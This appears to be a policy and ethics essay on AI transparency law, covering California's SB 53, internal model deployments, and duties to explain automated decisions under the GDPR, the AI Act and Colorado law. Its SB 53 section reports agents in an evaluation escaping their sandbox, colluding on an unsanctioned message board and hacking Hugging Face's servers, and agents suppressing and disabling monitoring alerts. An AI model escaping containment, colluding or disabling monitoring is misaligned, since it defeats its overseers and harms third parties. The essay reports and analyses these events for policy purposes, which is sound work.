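The public can't yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary until January 2027. That summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may not show which companies report.

Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in the second half of the year. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, says it is unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of them. If the Office of Emergency Services' summary shows only a handful of incidents, that might mean that the year was safe, that companies failed to report, or that the law's definition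 excluded nearly everything that happened.

It is also hard to tell how much the law changed what companies publish. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made publication compulsory and the promises enforceable, but a company with a framework on its website in 2026 might have published it without the law.

Some of the more informative disclosures went beyond what the law requires. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* cites Anthropic's statement that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported an average fourfold gain in productivity, and OpenAI's statement that researchers had used its coding system to monitor and debug the training of later versions. Other disclosures were vague, such as Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development",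 which lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge the risk.

Officials have yet to settle much of the implementation. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incoming incident reports. The first year is therefore a poor test of what the law could do with experienced staff and clear guidance, but a better one of the statute's definitions and promises, which two events strained.

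### Rewriting a promise: Anthropic's pause commitments

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, regardless of what its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. These were among the most demanding commitments any frontier developer had made.

SB 53 does little to prevent a change like this. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of the change up to a month after the developer makes it. No official has to approve the change, and the new promises can be weaker than the old ones. The attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but a developer that expects to break it can amend it first.

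There is a reasonable case for allowing companies to revise their safety commitments. They learn which precautions work, and they might never make a promise they could not withdraw. A developer might also believe that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. But a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to amend it. If the company can amend it then, the commitment provides much less safety than it appears to.

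The only penalty left is the reaction of readers, which in this case took months. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported on a statement whose organisers held the February decision against the company. Critics could respond because the change was public, which counts in favour of disclosure, but they could not make the company restore its promise.

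California may now set some of the terms itself. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended that the state write baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A baseline would stop companies from weakening their promises below a set level. For promises above that level, a simpler fix would be to require notice before any weakening takes effect, so that customers and officials could respond while the old promise still applied.

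### An incident outside the definition: Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the AI escaped its isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

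SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The remaining category is deception of the developer. The agents attacked another company, but they had also escaped OpenAI's controls. Whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, is open to argument. It is also unclear whether the exception for evaluations applies, because a test designed to measure hacking may not count as one designed to elicit deception. Wiener, who wrote the law, has treated the break-in as outside it, while Bauer-Kahan's office calls the question unclear. A company's lawyers would have had to decide within 15 days, with a strong incentive to read the definition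 narrowly.

The public found out within weeks, but Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself, as victims usually can. A reporting duty matters more when a model escapes its controls inside the company and no outsider notices.

Even a report to the state might have contained very little. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The public knows how many agents joined the attack because METR investigated, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to give any such investigator access.

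On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta alleges the company is a public nuisance for knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security are deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

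The nuisance claim doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. It also offers remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53's fine of up to $1 million would hardly make a company of OpenAI's size change how it tests models.

OpenAI's own disclosures form part of the case against it. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Disclosure contributed to a lawsuit here, as supporters of disclosure would hope. But other developers will have noticed, and a company that expects a lawsuit is safest publishing only what it must. Because voluntary disclosure becomes riskier, it matters more that legal disclosure requirements cover the right events.

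Bauer-Kahan has introduced a bill to widen these requirements. It would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like those of 2026, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. A lower threshold will bring in more trivial reports, the problem that led Bommasani and colleagues to recommend starting with a narrow scope. But dozens of incidents may all have fallen outside the current definition, so the greater danger seems to be that the state will learn of too few.

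### Models that never leave the company

The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, when no release report was required yet. SB 53 requires that report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties for use. Giving it to outside evaluators doesn't count as deployment. A developer could therefore use its best model for months to write code, run experiments and train a successor without publishing anything about that model.

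The law requires published frameworks to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send its periodic summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The European code likewise requires model reports to describe how a model has been used in developing or overseeing other models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds that neither specifies what information developers should disclose about these deployments. As a result, two companies could both comply but produce documents that officials can't compare.

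The paper argues that disclosure should depend on the work a model does rather than whether customers can buy it. It focuses on "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems. A flawed or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data. Customers might then receive a model that is dangerous because of an earlier model they never saw.

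For these models, the paper proposes that developers answer questions such as:

- How long do they usually work without human direction?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- What share of the company's internal AI computing goes to them?
- Has the company tested whether they can consistently fool its monitoring systems?
- Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access?

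The answers would be far more useful than a statement that a model was "widely used". If human experts reviewed 90 percent of training changes in one quarter and 20 percent in the next, an official would know to ask why, whatever the company's summary concluded about the risk.

Publishing all of this could do harm. News of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research might prompt rivals to speed up their own. Attackers or a misaligned model could use details of the monitoring to evade it. The paper's solution is for developers to publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. Developers would also report results on relevant public tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

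Several proposals in 2026 would put duties of this kind into law. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group ARI to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. A draft federal bill would go further on verification. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would combine transparency duties like SB 53's with regular audits by independent organisations.

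California's more ambitious November recommendations would require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, along with information about AI-run research. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's office argues that unchecked AI-run research could leave people unable to see or control how the technology develops.

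A cap would give developers a stronger reason to understate AI's role in their reports. At present, a company that reveals how much of its research AI does risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. If the state could limit that research, a company that reported the same figure could lose its lead over competitors. It might then count a five-minute check by a person as review, or describe a model that chose the experiments as an assistant to the person who approved them. Officials would need access to the underlying records, and agreed definitions of "review" and "human input", before they could rely on the numbers.

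## Ethical duty: why people may be owed information about AI

The laws on frontier developers do not help a woman whose bank refuses her a loan on the advice of an AI model. Those laws are concerned with large models and with harms such as deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas her loss is far smaller and the bank's model may be small enough to run on a laptop. If the bank owes her information, the duty comes from how it dealt with her.

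Suppose she applied on the bank's website. She ticked a box to let the bank use her data, and a chat assistant called Emma took her through the questions. A scoring model the bank had bought from a software company then put her below the bank's cutoff. At least four arguments support telling her something, but they differ on what she should be told.

### Consent

Looking through a stranger's finances is normally wrong. When a bank's customer ticks a consent box, her consent is supposed to make it permissible, but it can do so only if she knew roughly what she was agreeing to. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, doubts that uninformed consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. So if the bank wants to rely on her consent, it must first tell her what it plans to do with her data.

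In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person who gave it. She finds the common explanation, that consent protects autonomy, obscure, because consent matters just as much when people choose thoughtlessly. Her account requires less of the bank, which wouldn't have to describe how the model works but couldn't hide that the software company will keep the customer's records to train its next model.

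Ticking a consent box may show very little. Lazar notes that consent counts only if a person has a reasonable alternative to giving it. If every bank in town uses the same model, a clearer privacy notice won't give a customer anywhere else to go. Her data may also help the model judge similar people who haven't consented. The consent argument is a good reason to inform people before using their data, but doing so may not meet all the bank's obligations.

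### Explanations that people can use

After the refusal, she will probably want to know why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that she has a right to know, based on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This is the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt to their rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to influence the rules that govern them, plan around those rules and challenge mistakes.
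2. In institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid, decisions are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things.
3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this ability.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
5. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
6. So people have a right to explanations from those decision-makers.

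To plan, the applicant needs a causal explanation of what she would have to change, but to challenge the decision, she needs the rule and the bank's reasons for it, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, and she pays $1,800 a month out of $4,000, or 45 percent. Knowing this, she can see that paying off a car loan of $300 a month would bring her down to 37.5 percent. She may also notice that the bank has counted a student loan she finished repaying last year. Telling her only that her score was too low would not have helped her plan or challenge the decision.

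Vredenburgh defends the fourth premise against the objection that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same score and no lawyer in the family would not have known they had grounds to complain. If the employer had to explain why it thought the test was relevant to the job, such applicants would have had something to dispute.

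The fifth premise is harder to defend. A simple explanation may be inaccurate, a full one may be unreadable, and tailoring one to every applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people the general rules and free help from experts in using them, like the help caseworkers give in welfare offices.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme suggests that telling people a system's general rules can be enough. To find people who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits, the government used an algorithm that assumed they earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once public campaigns had explained the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing in detail how the system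 had handled their own case.

But that rule was very simple. A credit model that combines hundreds of variables may have no rule that is both short and true. Babic and Cohen raise a similar worry about current methods of explaining AI decisions. Vredenburgh thinks the explanation owed depends on the stakes. Trivial decisions need none. If an important decision distributes benefits, such as a job that many people are competing for, a fairly abstract explanation may do. If it imposes harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the institution should not use a process that leaves them unable to learn how to meet its rules. Vredenburgh discusses credit as an entitlement, so the right to an explanation might require the bank to give up a model that nobody can explain, even if that model predicts repayment better.

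### Deception

The applicant may have thought that Emma was a loan officer. If so, she might have taken "I'll see what I can do" as a promise that a person would look at her file. According to the argument from deception, it is wrong to create or exploit a false belief in someone who will rely on it, and a bank does this when it knowingly lets a machine pass for a person. O'Neill argues that deceivers do not treat others as moral equals, because they exempt themselves from obligations that they rely on others to keep. Her lectures dealt with public institutions and the press, well before chatbots were common, but her point readily applies to chatbots. The argument holds even if Emma gives better advice than any of the bank's staff.

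The same reasoning applies to synthetic media, meaning images, sound or video that AI has generated. People treat recordings as evidence because they assume that something happened in front of the camera. Suppose the bank's website shows a video of a delighted customer who got her loan in ten minutes, but the video is AI-generated and neither the customer nor the loan exists. The bank is relying on viewers' trust in recordings, even though the video doesn't record a real event.

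O'Neill distinguishes deception from honest mistakes and from secrecy. A bank doesn't deceive anyone by not mentioning that its telephone menu is automated, and neither does a film studio that generates a dragon. Silence becomes deceptive when a company knows that people will draw the wrong conclusion and lets them. The argument therefore supports telling people in those cases, but a duty to label everything AI produces would need another reason. It also doesn't cover the refusal itself, since the applicant can learn that Emma is a machine and still not know why she can't have the loan.

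### Power

Lazar's main argument concerns power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Lazar thinks that power is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-government, even when its holders use it wisely. The argument has five steps:

1. Some organisations use AI to govern people, which means setting, applying and enforcing the rules by which an institution works.
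2. When the stakes are high, they may normally do so only if they follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern.
3. They meet these conditions only if those people can find out that they do.
4. People can find this out only if the organisation can explain its decisions.
5. So the organisation owes them explanations.

The third step, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement, is the least obvious. In one of his examples, a town uses a computer to select 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When a constable orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident can't tell the constable from a busybody, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. Similarly, people who can't tell whether their institutions treat them as equals do not have equal relations with those institutions.

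The explanations Lazar wants are mostly about procedure. They should show which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar people alike and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. They should also show who made the important choices and where their authority came from. None of this requires a technical account of how the model works.

A bank with many competitors arguably doesn't govern anybody, but if most banks buy the same credit score, the company that sells it could change who gets credit across a whole country by altering how its model treats part-time income. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict reoffending. Its maker can influence bail decisions in dozens of places by adopting a different definition of fairness.

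Lazar assumes that the authority to govern comes from democratic authorisation. The software company could reply that it merely sells a product, and a bank could say that its right to decide comes from owning the money it lends. This is probably the main dispute in applying the argument to private companies. The argument is much stronger against a welfare agency, which acts in the public's name.

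Unlike Vredenburgh, Lazar thinks that organisations owe these explanations primarily to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. If the bank refused the applicant for good reasons, she may have no complaint of her own, but her fellow citizens could still object to lending rules that they never authorised and can't examine. They don't need an explanation of every refusal, as long as they or their representatives can get one when they ask. Like the public-welfare justification, Lazar's view makes the public the recipient of explanations, but his reason is that citizens are entitled to know how others govern them, whether or not the knowledge leads to better laws.

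### How these arguments differ from arguments about consequences

If a bank could prove that its model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did, and that giving applicants reasons would never change a decision, it would remove the safety case for disclosure and most of the public-welfare case. The ethical arguments would largely still apply, because an applicant would still have agreed to something she didn't understand, or confided in a machine she took for a person. Lazar compares efficient but unaccountable power to a wise and kindly dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow.

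Unlike the requirements in SB 53, the duty to explain a decision doesn't depend on the size of the model. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to do on a pocket calculator, yet the people who received its debt notices had as strong a claim to an explanation as anyone refused by a frontier model.

Consequences still matter, because Vredenburgh's right doesn't cover trivial decisions and Lazar's standards relax when little is at stake. But Vredenburgh weighs consequences differently, by asking whether a rule can be justified to each person it affects. Saving a million customers a few cents each would therefore not automatically outweigh one applicant's serious complaint.

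People can sometimes waive these claims. The applicant might tell the bank that she doesn't want to hear its reasons, just as the audience at a magic show agrees to be fooled. But she has to know what she is giving up, and her waiver, like consent, means little if the bank makes it a condition of the loan. She also can't waive the explanation that Lazar thinks the bank or the software company owes everybody else.

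### Does openness achieve anything by itself?

*The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009) describes transparency as a "pro-ethical condition" that can help or harm ethical principles, rather than as an ethical principle itself. Accountability and informed consent depend on information, while privacy and copyright restrict its flow. False, partial or excessive information can damage all of these principles.

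Defenders of the four arguments can accept most of this, since none of the arguments depends on openness being good in itself. But information can serve a principle in different ways. Sometimes it is helpful but not necessary, like a smoke alarm in a house that could be safe without one. Informed consent, however, requires information, so telling the applicant what will happen to her data is part of getting her consent. Lazar says much the same about legitimacy.

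Turilli and Floridi's view counts against a general duty to be open. It suggests that anyone who demands a disclosure should be able to name the principle it serves. They also argue that organisations should disclose how they produced their information. For example, a bank that tells an applicant she scored 540 tells her almost nothing unless she knows what went into the score.

O'Neill is more sceptical. She observed that public trust in Britain seemed to have fallen as openness increased, and argued that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does. People trust their doctors without knowing everything about them. Openness can even make people less honest, because they may distort the truth if they know their words will become public.

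The observation about Britain is weak evidence, since O'Neill herself doubts that the polls show a real fall in trust. The duty to explain also doesn't depend on trust. If an applicant trusts the bank less after hearing its reasons, the bank has still given her what it owed her. O'Neill's stronger objection is that information helps people place their trust well only if they can test it. An applicant usually can't tell a bank's real reason from a plausible made-up one. A duty to explain therefore has to include a way to check the explanation, such as letting the applicant see her file or letting an independent expert test the model.

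People can also see a system without understanding it, or understand it without being able to change anything. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, recall a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." They suggest that the scene would only have become more absurd if the official had turned the screen round to show an incomprehensible algorithm. They recommend giving reasons for decisions rather than exposing the whole process. Their focus is on what makes the public accept decisions, but Vredenburgh and Lazar also want rules and reasons more than code.

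Lack of control is a more serious problem. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation of why someone's benefits stopped can't overturn the decision unless there is an appeals process. If the bank's refusal is final, telling the applicant about the student loan it wrongly counted will mostly annoy her. That undermines the argument from self-advocacy, but the bank still has duties not to deceive her and to get her informed consent. Experts could also become a new source of dependence. *Beyond transparency*, which examines how governments use machine learning, argues that the popular approaches of full transparency and explaining what would have changed a decision promise to empower individuals but leave them in problematic relationships of dependence. Providing experts for free would not remove that problem, although it is better for the applicant to depend on an adviser who works for her than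 on the bank.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. That could reveal a model that treats one group unfairly, but it would not tell this applicant about the student loan. Outcomes are also hard to judge in lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lazar raises the same problem about defendants kept in jail, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. He contrasts these cases with medicine, where patients can reasonably accept a treatment nobody can explain because trials can show that it works and doctors usually share their patients' interests.

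Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. This seems right about a rule covering every automated decision, including song recommendations, but it is a weaker objection to a right limited to serious decisions such as refusing credit.

Companies object, more practically, that people who know the rules will game them. Vredenburgh's causal explanations partly avoid this problem, because borrowers learn what makes people likely to repay, and those who act on it become more likely to repay themselves. Where secrecy is necessary, Lazar would have organisations explain themselves privately to the public's representatives. This satisfies the duty to the political community, but the applicant still gets no explanation.

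### Why ask more of machines than of people?

A human loan officer might also refuse an applicant and give a reason that isn't the real one. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque. It quotes a researcher as saying that much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-dressed young person has a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one. People are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. It can therefore seem unfair to demand access to a machine's inner workings.

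Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out this reasoning in order to reject it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want the AI systems to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful, because if loan officers explain their decisions badly, that may be a reason to expect better of them too.

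The first premise looks weaker when we compare institutions instead of minds. Lazar points out that a bank can say what procedure its officer followed, what evidence he used and who authorised him, without knowing his private motives. There are also reasons to ask more of a model than of an officer. A flawed model affects everyone it scores, not just the customers of one branch, as a prejudiced officer would. A credit model also has no right to privacy of the kind that protects people from having their thoughts inspected.

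Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and dispute only its form. They want explanations to give the kind of reasons people give one another, in terms of beliefs and goals, and think details of a system's architecture would usually be unhelpful. This is close to what Vredenburgh and Lazar ask for. Such reasons may not be enough when something has gone wrong inside the model. If a software fault caused the refusal, everyday reasons could hide it, and an auditor would need the technical details even though the applicant would not.

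### Developer or deployer?

The bank dealt with the applicant, but the software company knows how the model works. Vredenburgh's right to explanation is a claim against decision-makers, here the bank, so it does the applicant little good if the bank can't explain the model.

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a system for scoring teachers that helped the city decide whom to fire. An outside organisation, Mathematica Policy Research, had developed the complex, proprietary model, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

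An employer or a bank that owes people explanations shouldn't be able to escape that duty by buying a model it doesn't understand. It must get the necessary information from the developer before it uses the model, or choose a different one. The developer also has a duty, at least if it sells the model for making decisions of this kind, because it knows that its customers will have to explain them. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding this information. Vredenburgh argues that a duty to explain gives lawmakers reason to revisit the intellectual-property rules that protect opaque decision-making.

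The developer couldn't do the explaining alone, because it doesn't know where the bank set its cutoff or whether her file is accurate.

| What the applicant may need to know | Who has the information | Who should tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Emma is a machine | Bank | Bank |
| The cutoff and the reasons for it | Bank | Bank |
| What the score measures and how often it is wrong | Software company | Bank, with the company's help |
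| Whether her records helped to train the model | Software company | Software company, or the bank on its behalf |

Developers sometimes owe people information directly. A company that trains a model on patients' records has used those patients' data, even if it never meets them. A company that designs Emma to deny being a machine takes part in the deception, even though the bank runs the chat. And if Lazar is right that a widely used score governs access to credit, its developer owes the public an explanation of the rules behind it. But when someone posts a generated clip as genuine, the deception is theirs rather than the developer's. The developer can't know how users will present what they make, though it can build in marks that help viewers recognise AI-generated material.

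A public body that buys the model also faces a problem of authority. Governments often hire contractors to turn laws into software, and Lazar notes that these contractors have no authority to adapt the law in the process. He wants an audit trail that connects each decision to the person who made it and to the source of that person's authority. Without one, the agency can blame the software, and the contractor can say it only followed the agency's instructions.

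Under these arguments, a developer owes less the further it is from the applicant. A frontier developer may have trained the general-purpose model that the software company adapted for credit scoring, without knowing that any bank would use it. The ethical arguments give that developer a reason to document its model honestly for its customers, but publishing a plan for preventing catastrophes needs a safety justification.

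## Notices, labels and explanations: rules built on duties to individuals

A 1995 European Union directive gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, is now the main source of that right. The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado law add explanation rules, and the AI Act and a California law cover AI-generated media. These laws put some of the duties to individuals into practice, though parts of them make more sense as protection for the public.

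### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank, for example, can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her state her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to tell her, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Under Article 15, she can request this information and a copy of her data.

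None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the law's preamble, and scholars argued for years about whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her information showing that she had very good credit, which did not explain why she was refused the contract.

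In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, declined to make the agency disclose more. CK went back to court, where an expert said she should receive her own data, the formula behind the score, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

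The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation", but it didn't adopt the expert's list. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

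The credit agency had to give this explanation, even though the phone company had turned CK away. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. So if the bank buys scores from an outside agency and generally follows them, the loan applicant can ask the agency to explain. If the bank calculates the scores itself, she would ask the bank.

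### What a company may withhold

An applicant with a right to this explanation should learn which of her data the model used, how it reached its result in terms she can follow, and what the result means for her. She can also get a copy of the data, which would show that the bank had counted the student loan she repaid last year. The company doesn't have to give her its full algorithm.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data can't simply decide to withhold it. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. This procedure resembles Lazar's proposal that organisations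 with a good reason for secrecy explain themselves privately to the public's representatives, but under the GDPR the applicant should still get some information.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer considers an automated credit score alongside other evidence before refusing a loan, the bank may not owe the applicant an explanation of the score.

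Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might tell her that its officers refuse anyone who scores below 560 unless there are special circumstances, and that she scored 540, mainly because of her debts.

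Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR takes priority where both could apply. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the ruling in CK's case should also guide explanations under Article 86, since both laws call for "meaningful" information. BEUC also wants explanations to help people notice breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. This goes well beyond the text of Article 86, and it seems unrealistic to expect a bank to tell a rejected applicant that its oversight was poor.

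Few people may be able to use Article 86 for some time. It has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify uses like these as high-risk have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their designs change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps its current scoring model unchanged could therefore argue that Article 86 never applies to it. The GDPR would still apply if the model made the decision alone.

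### Colorado: explanations without a duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces it. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

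Colorado's rewritten AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) reports that companies must notify people before such decisions and explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Consumers can also correct inaccurate information and sometimes have a person reconsider the decision. However, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, points out that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt.

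If the loan applicant lived in Colorado and her bank wasn't exempt, she could learn that the bank had wrongly counted her student loan and have the record corrected. She might also learn that the model marked her down because of her neighbourhood. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so she could challenge that part of the model only under other discrimination laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies no longer have to conduct impact assessments, which might have revealed the problem before the bank refused anyone.

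She also couldn't sue if the bank ignored her, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. This is odd if the bank owes the explanation to her. CK could pursue her own case for years over a €10 phone contract, but a Coloradan has to rely on the attorney general to take up hers.

### Who checks the explanation?

All these laws let the company write its own explanation. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that this replaces transparency with something weaker. Transparency originally meant that outsiders could inspect primary material such as documents, data or code. An explanation is an account written by a company with a strong interest in looking good, and often nobody outside the company checks it.

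Busuioc and colleagues point out that engineers often explain a complex model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model may weigh factors differently from the original, or use different factors altogether. They quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who observes that if an explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. They also cite research showing that a model's owners can manipulate these explanations to hide its biases from auditors.

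Even when an explanation has to be accurate, the bank can choose which factors to mention. Suppose the applicant scored 540 and the cutoff was 560. Paying off her car loan would have added 25 points, and living in a richer neighbourhood would have added 30. Either change would have got her the loan, so the bank could truthfully mention the car loan and leave out the neighbourhood. The Court of Justice suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough. The bank would also have to tell her that it had used her address, but if her address were one of forty items on a list, she would have little reason to suspect that it had mattered.

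One reply is that individuals need reasons, which source code wouldn't give them. Busuioc and colleagues quote Joshua Kroll and co-authors, who argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and that it can help tax cheats and terrorists game the systems meant to catch them. The Court of Justice agreed, at least, that a formula doesn't explain a decision to the person affected.

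Busuioc and colleagues accept that most people couldn't interpret the code. But journalists, researchers and regulators can, and they could report problems on other people's behalf. The reply shows that code is the wrong thing to send to the applicant, but it doesn't show that nobody should inspect it. CK could see that her explanation didn't fit the refusal, but a court and an expert had to work out what was missing. Most people would have given up on the phone contract long before the Court of Justice ruled, more than five years after the first Austrian judgment. The Austrian court then still had to apply the ruling.

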